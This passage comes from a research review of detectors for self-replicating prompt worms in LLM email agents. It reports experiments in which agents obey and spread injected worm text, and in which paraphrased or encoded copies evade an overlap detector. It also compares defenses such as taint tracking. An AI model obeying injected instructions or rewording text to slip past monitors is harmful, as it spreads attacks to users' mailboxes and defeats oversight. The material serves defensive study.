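DonkeyRail then scored the first agent's reply against the ten stored emails the agent had read. Xiao ran it only after each chain had finished, so an alert could not stop a chain or change its result.

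### Worm texts and legitimate requests

The 72 worm texts combine each of 12 framings, which are different ways of introducing the procedure, with each of six forms: unaltered, paraphrased, reformatted, reordered, indirectly quoted and encoded. Ordinary software produced the unaltered and encoded texts, and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote the rest. Xiao fixed all the texts before the test and did not use detector scores to choose among them. Each text then went through one chain of GPT-6 Luna agents and one chain of GPT-6.1 Sol agents.

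The form describes only the text that the first agent reads, so the detector can still catch a paraphrased text if the agent copies it word for word.

To produce the legitimate replies, each model carried out four tasks: acknowledging a message, quoting a stored record word for word, paraphrasing a record, and reusing a whole record as a template. The records contained no worm text, and the requests for quotation and template reuse explicitly asked for copying. Each model produced 192 test replies, 48 for each task. Xiao used another 192 replies per model, with different requests and record formats, to set a stricter threshold, and also checked whether each reply did what the user had asked.

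### Eight of 19 functional outputs missed

These are the results of the main run at the default threshold of 0.5 and at the stricter one:

| Agent model | Threshold | Functional outputs | Caught | Missed | Legitimate replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.5 | 19 of 72 | 11 | 8 | 70 of 192 (36.5%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | Stricter | 19 of 72 | 1 | 18 | 15 of 192 (7.8%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.5 | 0 of 72 | – | – | 98 of 192 (51.0%) |
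| GPT-6.1 Sol | Stricter | 0 of 72 | – | – | 69 of 192 (35.9%) |

At the default threshold, DonkeyRail caught 11 of the 19 functional outputs on Luna, a recall of 58% (95% interval 35% to 77%). On the stored data in its public code, it had caught all 1,495 worms. The Luna sample is small, but even the upper end of the interval is far below the earlier result.

Some of the missed outputs scored no higher than an ordinary reply might. One, from a reformatted text, had a METEOR value of 0.21 and a score of 0.013. The next two agents received tickets 812170 and 812207 and answered correctly with 812177 and 812214. The chain described earlier, which began with ticket 107588, started from an encoded text in a previous run of the same experiment. DonkeyRail gave its first reply a score of 0.007. A threshold low enough to catch outputs like these would probably also flag many ordinary replies.

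The public code labelled most of its stored worm replies by checking for a fixed phrase from the original worm text. None of Luna's first replies contained that phrase, so a tester who relied on it would have counted no infections.

Sol produced no functional outputs and no correct sums in 216 replies. The detector's recall on Sol is therefore undefined, and it raised 98 false alerts on Sol's legitimate replies. Zero in 72 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% for texts like these, and other texts might work better on Sol. Sol also used a small amount of reasoning before answering, while Luna used none, which complicates the comparison between the models.

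### Alerts on permitted copying

Nearly all the false alarms came from the two tasks that required copying. The following figures are for the default threshold, with 48 replies per task and model:

| Task | Luna: task completed | Luna: flagged | Sol: task completed | Sol: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Quotation | 22 | 37 | 47 | 48 |
| Paraphrase | 44 | 2 | 47 | 2 |
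| Template reuse | 8 | 31 | 46 | 48 |

DonkeyRail flagged every quotation and template reply that contained the complete requested text, 30 from Luna and 93 from Sol. Luna had fewer false alarms mainly because it copied badly. It failed the completion check in 66 of its 96 copying tasks, and all 28 of its copying replies that escaped an alert were among those failures. If Luna had copied as completely as Sol, it would probably have had about 98 false alarms too. (The check is strict and can reject a reply over a small formatting change.)

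If the software blocked every flagged reply, Luna would complete 90 tasks instead of 122, and Sol would complete 93 instead of 188. Virtual Donkey was designed to ask the user for a review instead, so users would have extra reviews to do. A user who asked for a quotation would get a warning nearly every time the assistant supplied it in full.

The overall false-alarm rates of 36.5% and 51% depend heavily on the mix of tasks, and Xiao doesn't present them as estimates for real email. Half of the test replies came from copying tasks, which is probably far more than in most people's email. If one reply in 20 were a quotation or a filled-in template and the rest were simple acknowledgments, the same results would give a false-alarm rate of about 3.5% for Luna and 5% for Sol. Acknowledgments caused no alerts, which is consistent with the low rates that Cohen and colleagues found for ordinary answers.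 A support desk that sends standard paragraphs all day would have a much higher rate, because most of its replies would be copies.

One possible fix is to ignore passages that the reply marks as quoted. Xiao tried this on the data from the previous run by removing quoted lines, code blocks and marked procedure sections before scoring. Recall fell from seven of 13 functional outputs to zero, and all 128 false alarms remained. Evidently, the detector had been catching the worms through the removed passages, while the legitimate copies still had enough matching text elsewhere to trigger it.

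A different rule, which looked for an unquoted result line, caught 10 of the 13 and flagged no legitimate replies. But Xiao finalized that rule after seeing the data, and it depends on knowing exactly what the procedure makes an agent write, which an operator would not know for a new worm.

### A stricter threshold

To reduce false alarms, Xiao set the stricter threshold just above the fourth-highest score among the 192 calibration replies, which allows at most three false alarms in that set, or fewer than 2%.

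For both models, the resulting threshold produced no alerts on the calibration replies. This can happen only if the four highest scores were identical, which suggests that they came from nearly complete copies. In the previous run, the same rule gave a threshold of 0.99998. At a threshold this high, a worm reply sets off the detector only if it resembles a stored email about as closely as a full quotation does, and only one of the 19 functional outputs did.

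Recall fell partly because the calibration set included so much copying. An operator whose assistant never quotes could leave out the copying tasks and keep a lower threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail caught 11 of 19 functional outputs and flagged two of Luna's 96 acknowledgments and paraphrases, a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

The stricter threshold also failed to keep false alarms low on the test replies, flagging 15 from Luna and 69 from Sol. Both the requests and the record format had changed since calibration, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the previous run, where calibration and test replies shared request templates, the strict threshold raised no false alarms on the test replies but missed all 13 worms. A company that tunes the detector on last month's email could therefore get repeated false alarms when a new template is introduced.

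### The previous run and the six forms

The previous run used the same 72 worm texts with different ticket numbers. Its 192 legitimate test replies per model consisted of 64 acknowledgments, 64 quotations and 64 template replies. Luna produced 13 functional outputs, and the detector caught seven of them at the default threshold. The detector also flagged all 128 quotations and template replies from each model, but none of the acknowledgments. Sol again produced no functional outputs, although one of its agents computed a correct sum.

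Xiao breaks down Luna's results in this run by form:

| Form of the text the first agent read | Functional outputs (of 12) | Average METEOR of the first replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrased | 6 | 0.38 |
| Reformatted | 4 | 0.40 |
| Reordered | 0 | 0.32 |
| Indirectly quoted | 1 | 0.27 |
| Encoded | 2 | 0.24 |

The unaltered text never worked on Luna, while the paraphrased versions worked in half of the chains. Each row used the same 12 framings, so a difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but Xiao's data don't show what caused it. The unaltered procedure opens with a phrase from the Morris II work, which newer models may have learned to ignore. Luna might also be more likely to follow instructions it wrote itself. That explanation fits the paraphrased and reformatted texts but not the reordered ones, which Luna also wrote and which never worked.

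The result means that even if a worm text fails on a model, the same procedure may work in other words. A company that tested its assistant only with the published worm text could wrongly conclude that the assistant was immune.

The METEOR averages include replies that were not functional, so they don't measure how well the working copies were hidden. On average, replies to paraphrased and reformatted texts shared more wording with a stored email than replies to unaltered text did, probably because more of them carried the procedure. These averages of about 0.4 are close to the threshold at which an otherwise ordinary reply would set off the detector, so some functional outputs probably fall on each side of it.

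Recall was similar in the two runs, at 54% and 58%, but the texts that worked often differed. Seven texts produced functional outputs in both runs, six only in the previous run, 12 only in the main run, and 47 in neither. Xiao took only one sample per text, model and position in each run, so the data can't show how often a given text succeeds.

### An AUC of 0.53

Xiao compared Luna's functional outputs with its legitimate replies. The AUC was 0.41 in the previous run, 0.64 in the main run and 0.53 for both together, where guessing would give 0.5. Xiao concludes that the scores carry almost no information for separating propagation from authorized reuse.

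That conclusion needs care, because the legitimate replies also include acknowledgments and paraphrases. A detector that ranked every worm above every ordinary reply but below every permitted copy would have an AUC of 1 if none of the harmless replies were copies, 0.5 if half were, and 0.33 if two-thirds were. In the combined data, 224 of the 384 legitimate replies came from copying tasks, which would give this hypothetical detector an AUC of 0.42.

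A detector can therefore have an AUC of 0.53 without guessing at random on every kind of reply. In the main run, 11 of the 19 functional outputs scored at least 0.5 and no acknowledgment did, so DonkeyRail can partly separate worms from ordinary mail. The low AUC in the previous run fits the same explanation, because two-thirds of the legitimate replies in that run were complete copies. A separate AUC for each task would show more clearly where the ranking fails.

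Xiao also compared functional outputs with the other first replies from the worm chains, which had failed to spread the procedure through two more agents. The AUC was 0.76 for both runs together. Similar wording is some evidence that a reply to an infected email carries a working copy, but it is much less useful when the detector must also handle replies that copy text on request.

### How far the results apply

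The experiment comes from a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Cohen and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. There seems to be no other published test that runs an overlap detector on paraphrased worm text and checks whether later agents act on the output.

The evidence that DonkeyRail raises false alarms on full copies is strong. Across the two runs, it flagged all 379 quotation and template replies that passed the completion check. The detector's formulas also predict this result.

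The recall figure is much less certain. All 72 texts express one procedure, and the 32 functional outputs in the two runs came from only 25 of them. Xiao calculated the interval of 35% to 77% by resampling the 12 framings, so it reflects differences among those framings but not among different worms. A longer procedure might leave more matching text in the reply, and a simpler one less.

The drop from 100% to 58% has more than one possible cause, because Xiao changed the model, the emails, the worm text and the definition of an infection from those used for the stored data. To measure the effect of rewording alone, a tester would need working copies from the same model and mailbox, some exact and some reworded. The eight missed outputs show that working copies can escape the detector, but not what share of reworded copies would do so elsewhere.

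The relay has no search step that could miss the infected message, so the 26% of texts that produced functional outputs (19 of 72) is not a rate of spread. Testing with two later agents shows only that a copy survives for a short distance. The detection rates apply only to the first reply in each chain, but an operator could check every reply and might catch a worm at a later hop.

Adding seven to a number is also an unusually harmless task. The agents had no instruction forbidding extra lines, and a model might treat the sum as a reasonable addition to its reply but refuse to collect private data. The arithmetic makes it easy to see whether an agent followed the procedure, but success with it doesn't predict success with a harmful task.

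### Other evidence on reworded worm text

Experiments without an overlap detector support the finding that worm text can survive rewording. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their four action texts through chains of 20 hops, with 20 attempts at each hop. Between meetings, they erased everything except the file holding the agent's standing instructions. They measured what share of the 6-grams in each surviving text also occurred in the original.

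All four texts reached the 20th hop. Two remained mostly identical to their originals. A third, which told agents to run an installation script, kept only part of its wording. The fourth, which asked agents to write an advertisement, split into two groups of versions, one of which diverged completely from the original wording. When the researchers tested the surviving versions again for a single hop, some versions of the two changed texts infected more agents than the originals.

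These measurements compare each text with the first version, not with the text the agent has just read, so they can't show how much of the change happened in single hops. They would be evidence against Virtual Donkey only if much of it did. The researchers' texts also asked for exact copying, so they should be easier for an overlap detector to catch than texts without such a request.

In another test, Papadopoulos and colleagues had Claude rewrite their texts as faithfully as possible while removing recurring themes, such as consciousness and formal protocols. Over five hops, most of the rewritten action texts spread about as well as the originals, but the advertisement spread much less well on Gemini 3 Flash and the installation text spread better on Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewriting weakened texts that promoted an ideology more, especially harmful ones.

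These results weaken Cohen and colleagues' March 2024 suggestion that an assistant could reword every output as a defense. A faithful rewrite may keep the instructions working while removing the repeated wording that an overlap detector needs. The experiments don't test the defense directly. A rewriter told to remove instructions might break the worm, though it could also remove instructions the user wanted to send.

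Rewording weakens many worms, as it did on the direct route in *AgentWorm* and in the local copy of Moltbook. The texts that Zha and Wang optimized withstood rewording better, but the researchers did not run an overlap detector on them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts from the real Moltbook, dating up to March 18, 2026. They filtered these with keywords and then a language model, which left about 2,000 posts that seemed designed to spread themselves. They then looked for related posts by shared links or unusual names, by shared 10-grams, and by comparing embeddings, which can match texts on the same subject even when the wording differs. All three methods found essentially the same groups of posts.

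In nearly every group, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts, and activity ended soon after those accounts stopped posting. One group, which promoted an invented religion, continued a little longer, perhaps with human help. The researchers found no clear case of a text spreading from agent to agent, reworded or not. However, their first step selected posts by explicit phrases, so a worm that avoided those phrases would not have been among the 2,000.

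## What text overlap cannot show

An overlap score measures how much wording two texts share. An operator who receives an alert needs to know two other things, namely whether the reply will make another agent act on injected instructions and whether the user permitted the copying. The three answers can occur in many combinations:

| Reply | Shares much wording with a stored email? | Makes the next agent act? | User asked for the copying? |
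|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting confirmation with an exact copy of worm text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meeting confirmation with a reworded copy | Perhaps not | Yes | No |
| Worm text with an essential step missing | Yes | No | No |
| Quotation of a harmless email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Infected email that the user asked to forward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An overlap detector would probably raise the same alert for every reply except the reworded copy, which it may miss.

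Xiao constructed examples of both kinds of error. Removing a required instruction from a short procedure left BLEU at 0.82, ROUGE-L at 0.93 and METEOR at 0.94. With DonkeyRail's weights, this broken copy would score above 0.999. An encoded version that kept every instruction scored 0 on all three measures, which gives a DonkeyRail score of about 0.0005. Xiao checked these examples with a fixed text rule and did not give them to a model, so they show how the formulas behave but not how agents would respond.

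Whether a copy works also depends on the model that reads it, as the difference between Xiao's Luna and Sol agents suggests. Xiao did not give the same reply to both models, but a reply that worked on one and failed on the other would have the same overlap score either way.

### A phrase used as the label

Most of the stored worm replies in the Morris II data got their label from a search for a fixed role-play phrase. Xiao compared the phrase with the labels in each public data file:

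| Data file | Replies labelled as worms | Of these, replies with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,981 | 4,981 |
| Clinton emails | 1,434 | 1,434 |
| Link to a fraudulent website | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| Praise for Walmart | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Other jailbreaks | 1,579 | 86 |

No reply labelled harmless contained the phrase. In the jailbreak file, 86 worms contained it, so the labels for the other 1,493 must have come from a different rule. The 86 are about one in 18 of the worms, roughly the share expected if one of the 20 jailbreaks in that test contained the phrase. Using the phrase to find the worms in this file gives an AUC of 0.527, little better than guessing.

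Labelling outputs by whether they contain a particular phrase can hide a detector's failures. A reworded copy that works but lacks the phrase is labelled harmless, so the tester records a miss as a correct decision and a catch as a false alarm. Measured recall can stay at 100% however many such copies the detector misses.

The label and the detector also both depend on repeated wording. The detector gives it high scores, and the label records whether one piece of wording was repeated. Xiao calls this criterion contamination, a term from psychological measurement, and cites a study of language models that assess depression. The models did better when they read the interview that had also determined the patient's depression score, but this advantage did not carry over to a separate questionnaire that the patients filled in themselves.

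The phrase is still a reasonable label when a model copies the worm text exactly, as Gemini 1.5 Flash usually did in the first hops of the Enron experiment, but it becomes less reliable as the copies change.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a similar problem in AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with prompt injections. Five fixed attack strings appeared in 99.6% of the recorded sessions in which the attack succeeded and in no session without an attack, so a search for these strings separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.998. But the strings also appeared in 94.7% of sessions in which the attack failed. The same search would therefore have an AUC of only about 0.52, barely above chance, for telling whether the agent obeyed an attack.

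Abbasi and colleagues also trained a text classifier on AgentDrift, a different set of recorded sessions. It had an AUC of 0.999 on new sessions from AgentDrift but 0.520 on AgentDojo, apparently because it had learned the templates used to generate AgentDrift's data.

### A perfect AUC for the wrong label

Xiao proved that a detector's perfect AUC for identifying outputs that contain the phrase does not by itself guarantee anything about its AUC for identifying outputs that really work. The proof uses an invented population of outputs for which both AUCs are easy to calculate.

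Each output has two independent random numbers, S and U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. S is the detector's score. The proxy label C, which corresponds to the phrase, is 1 if S is greater than ½ and 0 otherwise. Every output with C = 1 therefore scores higher than every output with C = 0, so the AUC for C is 1.

The label for real behaviour, B, depends on a number a, which can have any value from 0 up to but not including 1. B equals C if U is at most a, and the opposite of C if U is larger, so the two labels agree for a share a of the outputs. Now pick one working output (B = 1) and one harmless output (B = 0) at random:

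- With probability a², the working output scores above ½ and the harmless one below, so the detector ranks them correctly.
- With probability 2a(1 − a), both scores fall in the same half, and the detector ranks them correctly half of the time.
- With probability (1 − a)², the working output scores below ½ and the harmless one above, so the detector ranks them wrongly.

The AUC for real behaviour is therefore

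a² + ½ × 2a(1 − a) = a

If the labels agree for 70% of the outputs, for example, the AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. If a = 0, the AUC is 0. Setting a = 1 would make B and C identical, so Xiao gets an AUC of 1 with a different label, in which B is 1 whenever S exceeds ¾. This label disagrees with C for a quarter of the outputs.

DonkeyRail's AUC of 0.998 on the stored replies thus sets no minimum for its AUC on working copies. The proof doesn't show that the AUC must fall when the label changes, since the same population allows an AUC of 1, and it gives no estimate of the likely drop. An AUC of 0 in this construction requires every output with the proxy label to be harmless and every output without it to work, and no email experiment has produced results like that. Xiao also plots 2,000 simulated outputs, but they follow the same assumptions and only confirm the algebra.

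Performance does carry over if the two labels pick out outputs with similar scores. Let ε₊ be the distance between the scores of outputs with B = 1 and those of outputs with C = 1, and let ε₋ be the same distance for B = 0 and C = 0. The distance here is total variation, which is the largest possible difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any given set of scores. Xiao shows that

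|AUC for B − AUC for C| ≤ ε₊ + ε₋

Suppose the phrase labels 1,000 replies as worms and 1,000 as harmless, and a relay test then finds that 30 of the supposed worms don't work and 10 of the supposedly harmless replies do. Correcting these 40 labels changes each group by about 3%, so ε₊ and ε₋ are each no more than about 0.03. A detector with an AUC of 0.998 for the phrase must then have an AUC of at least about 0.94 for working copies.

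Nobody can apply this bound to DonkeyRail yet, because it requires both labels for the same replies. The stored replies have no record of what later agents did with them. Xiao's replies have one, but none of them contains the phrase. Comparing DonkeyRail's AUC on the two sets wouldn't show how much the labels matter, because the sets differ in other ways too. To find that out, a tester would need to run the relay test on every reply from a model that still copies the phrase some of the time.

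### Permission that the text does not contain

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a customer's contact details for a colleague. The assistant should send the summary only if company policy allows the colleague to see those details, but the request, the stored record and the summary can be identical either way.

Xiao's second proposition generalizes this. If two situations look the same to a detector but require opposite decisions, a detector that always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong in one of them. A detector that answers at random does no better on average. If it permits the reply with probability p, it is right with probability p in one situation and 1 − p in the other, which averages to ½.

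To illustrate the proposition, Xiao wrote 64 pairs of contact summaries. The task, the stored contact details and the reply were identical within each pair, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A rule that saw only the text judged 64 of the 128 cases correctly, while a rule that also consulted the policy judged all 128 correctly. These numbers follow from the way Xiao built the pairs, so they are not evidence of how often hidden policies matter in real email. The limit comes from missing information, so a better similarity formula or a more capable model, given only the text, would still get one case in each pair wrong. Some agent systems already keep such policies outside the model and enforce them.

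DonkeyRail's false alarms on quotation have a simpler cause. The user's request contained the permission to quote, but DonkeyRail never uses the request. A detector that also read the request could avoid many of these alarms without access to any company policy.

Permission to copy a text is different from permission to run its instructions. A detector that ignored all requested copying would let a worm through whenever a user forwarded an infected email. Xiao's legitimate tasks used only records without worm text, so the experiment didn't measure how often this would happen.

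### One infected reply in 10,000

Even with correct labels and known permissions, most alerts will be false when worms are rare. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this argument in intrusion detection to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper and writes that researchers still do not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

If one reply in 10,000 carries a worm, a detector with perfect recall would catch it. At the 1.93% false-alarm rate that Xiao measured for DonkeyRail on the stored replies, the detector would also flag about 193 of the 9,999 harmless replies (9,999 × 0.0193). Someone who reviewed every alert would find one worm among about 194 alerts.

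The share of alerts that are correct is called precision. With π for the share of replies that carry a worm, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

For the same detector, precision changes as follows:

| Replies that carry a worm | False alerts for each true one | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 | 5% |
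| 1 in 10,000 | 193 | 0.5% |

Half of the replies in the stored data carried a worm. The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, because nobody has measured how common worms are in real email. A company with no worms would get only false alerts. The other assumptions favour the detector. If recall were 58%, as in Xiao's main run, there would be about 334 false alerts for each true one. If users sometimes asked for quotations and the false-alarm rate rose to 5%, there would be about 500 false alerts for each true one, even with perfect recall.

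To get only one false alarm for each true alert, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. If a tester finds no false alarms in n independent harmless replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing a rate of 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 harmless replies without a single alert, and the stored test set has 1,500.

Other kinds of detector have the same difficulty. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for prompt-injection detectors, calculates that a detector based on the language model DeBERTa has a precision of 89% when one text in ten is an injection, 43% when one in 100 is, and 7% when one in 1,000 is.

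Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that examine the record of an agent's tool calls. One had an AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it would raise 12.2 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.6%. That figure is for the test's usual mix of harmless sessions. Precision rose to 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and fell to 3.9% when all were difficult cases that resembled attacks. For an overlap detector, the difficult cases are quotations and filled-in templates, so a precision figure means little unless the tester states how many of them the test contained.

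The researchers also reviewed 11 published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. An operator who expects attacks to be rare would have to recalculate precision from recall and the false-alarm rate.

The way thresholds are set can also make detectors look better than they would in use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets each detector's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the same harmless texts that it uses for the evaluation. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. Xiao's stricter threshold failed to keep false alarms low on new requests, which shows how much the choice of texts can matter.

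The ratio of false alerts to true ones is highest when a worm has just arrived and few replies carry it. If the worm spreads until one reply in 100 is infected, the detector in the example raises only about two false alerts for each true one, but by then the worm has reached many mailboxes.

### Fred Cohen's proof about computer viruses

A perfect detector would avoid all of these errors. For conventional computer viruses, a proof from the 1980s rules one out. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave the argument, which also appears in his journal article *Computer Viruses* (1987). (He is not one of the researchers who built Morris II.)

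He defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, and the copy may differ from the original. Suppose that somebody has written a program D that examines any other program and always reports correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker can then write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D reports that the program is a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
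- If D reports that it is not a virus, the program infects other programs, so it is a virus.

D is wrong either way, so no such D can exist. Fred Cohen uses a similar argument to prove that no program can always decide whether two evolved versions of a virus do the same thing.

The proof concerns a detector that must be correct for every possible program. It also assumes that programs can carry out any computation, including running the detector on themselves, and that they have unlimited time and memory, as in the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Fred Cohen points out that any particular virus can still be detected. He suggests that defenders might accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others.

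Language models also blur the line between data and instructions. In 1987 Fred Cohen wrote that there is no fundamental distinction between data and programs, because the meaning of information depends on how the recipient interprets it. This describes an assistant reading an email quite well, but Cohen's proof does not automatically apply to the assistant.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines what such proofs imply for language models. It shows that no guard can perfectly separate harmful messages from harmless ones if the recipient can carry out any program written into a message, exactly and without limits on time or memory. An agent that reads documents may not meet that condition. It may ignore an instruction or make a mistake partway through, and prompt injection shows only that it sometimes obeys. An agent that can also run code comes closer,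 but its memory is still limited.

If a model's outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a complete list of the harmful ones would in principle be a perfect detector. Such a list is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 400 tokens. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for the kinds of rule that no program can decide in general, no single method can produce a correct detector for every length limit.

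These results also don't predict how often a detector will fail. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, some detector catches every harmful output while blocking harmless ones as rarely as one likes. They give no general way to build it, and an attacker can depart from the usual pattern. DonkeyRail's eight missed copies and its alerts on quotations therefore come from its three formulas for measuring shared wording, not from undecidability, and a different detector might avoid many of them.

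If a rule forbids a specified action, such as changing AGENTS.md, a monitor that observes every action and can stop each one will enforce the rule exactly, without predicting what any text will do. This doesn't help with an assistant that only writes email, because the action to control is sending a text, and the harm depends on what the next reader does with it.

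## Other ways to detect replication

DonkeyRail compares the wording of a reply with that of the stored emails used to generate it. A detector could also examine what a text means, how many people receive it, where an agent has stored it, how it affects the model's internal state, or what agents do after reading it. Researchers have tried most of these approaches, but often on attacks that do not copy themselves, so much of the evidence is indirect.

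### Comparing meaning

Assistants already search stored emails by using embedding algorithms to convert text into vectors, and a detector could compare a reply's vector with those of its sources. Texts on the same subject tend to have similar vectors even when they share few words, so this comparison could catch some reworded copies that an overlap detector misses. Computing the vectors also takes far less computation than generating the reply.

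Marinelli examined whether a worm text stands out from ordinary mail. He computed and plotted vectors for a Morris II worm text and for emails from the Clinton collection. The worm text lay close to two emails about Libya, and he concluded that training a classifier to find such texts from their vectors would be difficult. But he tested only one worm text, and a plot can show only two or three of the vectors' hundreds of dimensions, so the worm text might still differ from the emails in the others.

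A detector that compares a reply with its sources can catch a worm even if its text looks normal. Its main problem would be false alarms, because an ordinary reply is usually about the same subject as the email it answers, and a requested paraphrase has the same meaning as its source. DonkeyRail flagged few of the paraphrases in Xiao's tests. A detector that measured meaning perfectly would flag every faithful paraphrase, so it would miss fewer reworded worms but raise more alerts on rewording that the user asked for.

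A second language model acting as a judge could avoid some of these alerts, because it can also read the user's request. The judge would look for instructions in the reply that the user did not ask for, whatever their wording. This would require another model call for every message, which is why Cohen and colleagues rejected the idea for email. The judge would also have to read the worm text and might follow it.

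In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues proposed a judge of this kind called Inspector, an extra agent that reviews and corrects the other agents' messages. In *INFA-Guard* (2026), Zhou, Lu and colleagues compared Inspector with their own defense. They set up groups of agents in which a few spread wrong answers or malicious tool instructions, then measured the share of agents that misbehaved after three rounds of messages. With GPT-4o mini, Inspector reduced that share from 59.3% to 26.9% on commonsense questions and from 67.5% to 24.3% for tool attacks. With Qwen3-235B, it reduced the share on commonsense questions only from 79.3% to 76.3%.

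A reviewer can also increase the share of agents that misbehave. When *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Inspector on agents arranged in a chain, that share rose from 24.7% to 39.7% on mathematics questions. These figures don't measure recall for prompt worms, but they show that a judge's value can vary greatly with the model and the task.

### Counting senders and recipients

Conventional worms posed a similar problem because they could spread before anybody had written a signature for them. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes detecting worms by looking for content that appears repeatedly and travels between a growing number of computers, which a fast-spreading worm could hardly avoid.

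Their system, Earlybird, worked as follows:

1. It took overlapping 40-byte strings from the traffic that passed a point in the network and computed a short numerical fingerprint for each. To save work, it kept only a sample of the fingerprints.
2. It counted how often each fingerprint occurred.
3. For those that repeated, it counted the different addresses that sent and received the string.
4. When the counts passed their thresholds, it reported the string as a likely worm signature, which other equipment could use to block the traffic.

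Singh and colleagues ran Earlybird for months at the University of California, San Diego. They report that it found every worm and virus known to be active on the network, and several that were unknown at the time. Some harmless content also repeats and spreads. Lists of exceptions prevented false alarms from common protocol text, but spam and BitTorrent file sharing still caused them.

An email provider could apply the same method to passages in its assistants' drafts. A single requested quotation would not raise an alert, because it would involve only one sender and a few recipients. The method would therefore avoid many of DonkeyRail's false alarms, though newsletters, legal disclaimers and company templates would still need exceptions. The provider would also have to compare text across many people's mailboxes, which raises privacy questions that a detector inside one assistant doesn't.

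Counting senders also delays detection. If the threshold is 30 senders, about the number that Singh and colleagues used, 30 assistants will have sent the worm text before the first alert. That alert could still come early in a company with 10,000 mailboxes, but it would be too late to protect the first victims.

Rewording weakens the method quickly. A 40-byte string holds about seven English words. If every agent keeps each word with probability 0.9, independently, about 48% of the seven-word strings survive the first hop (0.9⁷), 2.5% survive five hops, and less than 0.1% survive ten. This gradual change affects an overlap detector less, because it compares each copy only with its immediate source.

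### Fragments that a worm has to keep

Some conventional worms change their code with every copy to avoid signatures. Newsome, Karp and Song (2005), in *Polygraph*, observed that such a worm usually can't change everything. To break into a program, it has to send certain protocol keywords in the right places, and often a particular memory address. Each fragment may be too short to serve as a signature by itself because it can also appear in harmless traffic, but several are much less likely to appear there together.

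Polygraph compared samples of suspicious traffic, extracted the fragments they shared and combined them into a signature. The signature could require all the fragments, in any order or in a fixed one, or it could add up weights assigned to the fragments present. Newsome and colleagues tested Polygraph on worms that varied their code, and it produced signatures that missed few copies and raised few false alarms.

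Natural-language worm text has no general equivalent of these fragments. A vulnerable program accepts only certain bytes, but a language model can follow the same instruction in thousands of wordings or in another language. A signature built from common phrases such as "include this in your reply" would miss many copies and match many harmless emails.

The harmful task may still require an exact string, such as a web address, command, file name or package name. When Zha and Wang optimized worm text to withstand summarizing and rewording, they made preserving such strings a separate goal. A Polygraph-style search could look for the address or package name that AgentWorm's link and skill routes depend on, but it would also need other evidence.

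A worm that spreads an opinion or an advertisement may need no exact string at all, as Papadopoulos and colleagues' advertising text showed.

### Following untrusted text through files

Zha and Wang's defense, called RTW-A, doesn't examine the wording. The agent's software labels text according to where it came from and keeps the label when the text enters a file. The defense targets a sequence of three events:

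tainted write to file f → exposed read of file f → high-risk action

A write is tainted if the content came from outside or from a model that had already read outside content. A read is exposed if it puts the file's contents into the model's input or into another component that acts on them, such as a configuration loader. A read is opaque, and always allowed, if an ordinary program reads the file and returns only an error code or a similarly limited result. High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands and changing files that load automatically.

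RTW-A interrupts this sequence at different points, depending on the kind of text:

- The agent can't change the files that define its identity and rules while it is running. An administrator has to update them separately. This would stop AgentWorm's change to AGENTS.md.
- The agent can write outside text to ordinary files, but the software refuses to load those files into the model's input while the agent can perform high-risk actions.
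- Notes for long-term memory go into a separate store. The software moves an entry to trusted memory only if it has a fixed format, an approved source, limited authority and an expiry date. Free-form instructions fail this check.
- When the model has to read something from outside, such as a web page or an email, the software marks the model's current state as contaminated. It then blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval.

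Zha and Wang found 31 files and stored records that entered the model's input. Only five entered through the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, and the other 26 entered through the user's prompt. Models obeyed injected text more often when it arrived in the user's prompt. Locking the identity and rule files would therefore leave most routes open, including the lists of pending jobs that their worm used.

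They prove that no worm can complete the sequence under RTW-A. If the text returns through a file, the software refuses the exposed read. If it arrives directly from outside, the software refuses the high-risk action that would store or forward it. The proof holds only if the software checks every relevant read and action, keeps labels between sessions and starts from a clean state, and if the model cannot remove a label.

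The guarantee doesn't cover human approval. The theorem assumes that the software denies high-risk actions after contamination, but the design also lets a person approve these actions or clear the label. A user can therefore spread the worm by approving an infected message.

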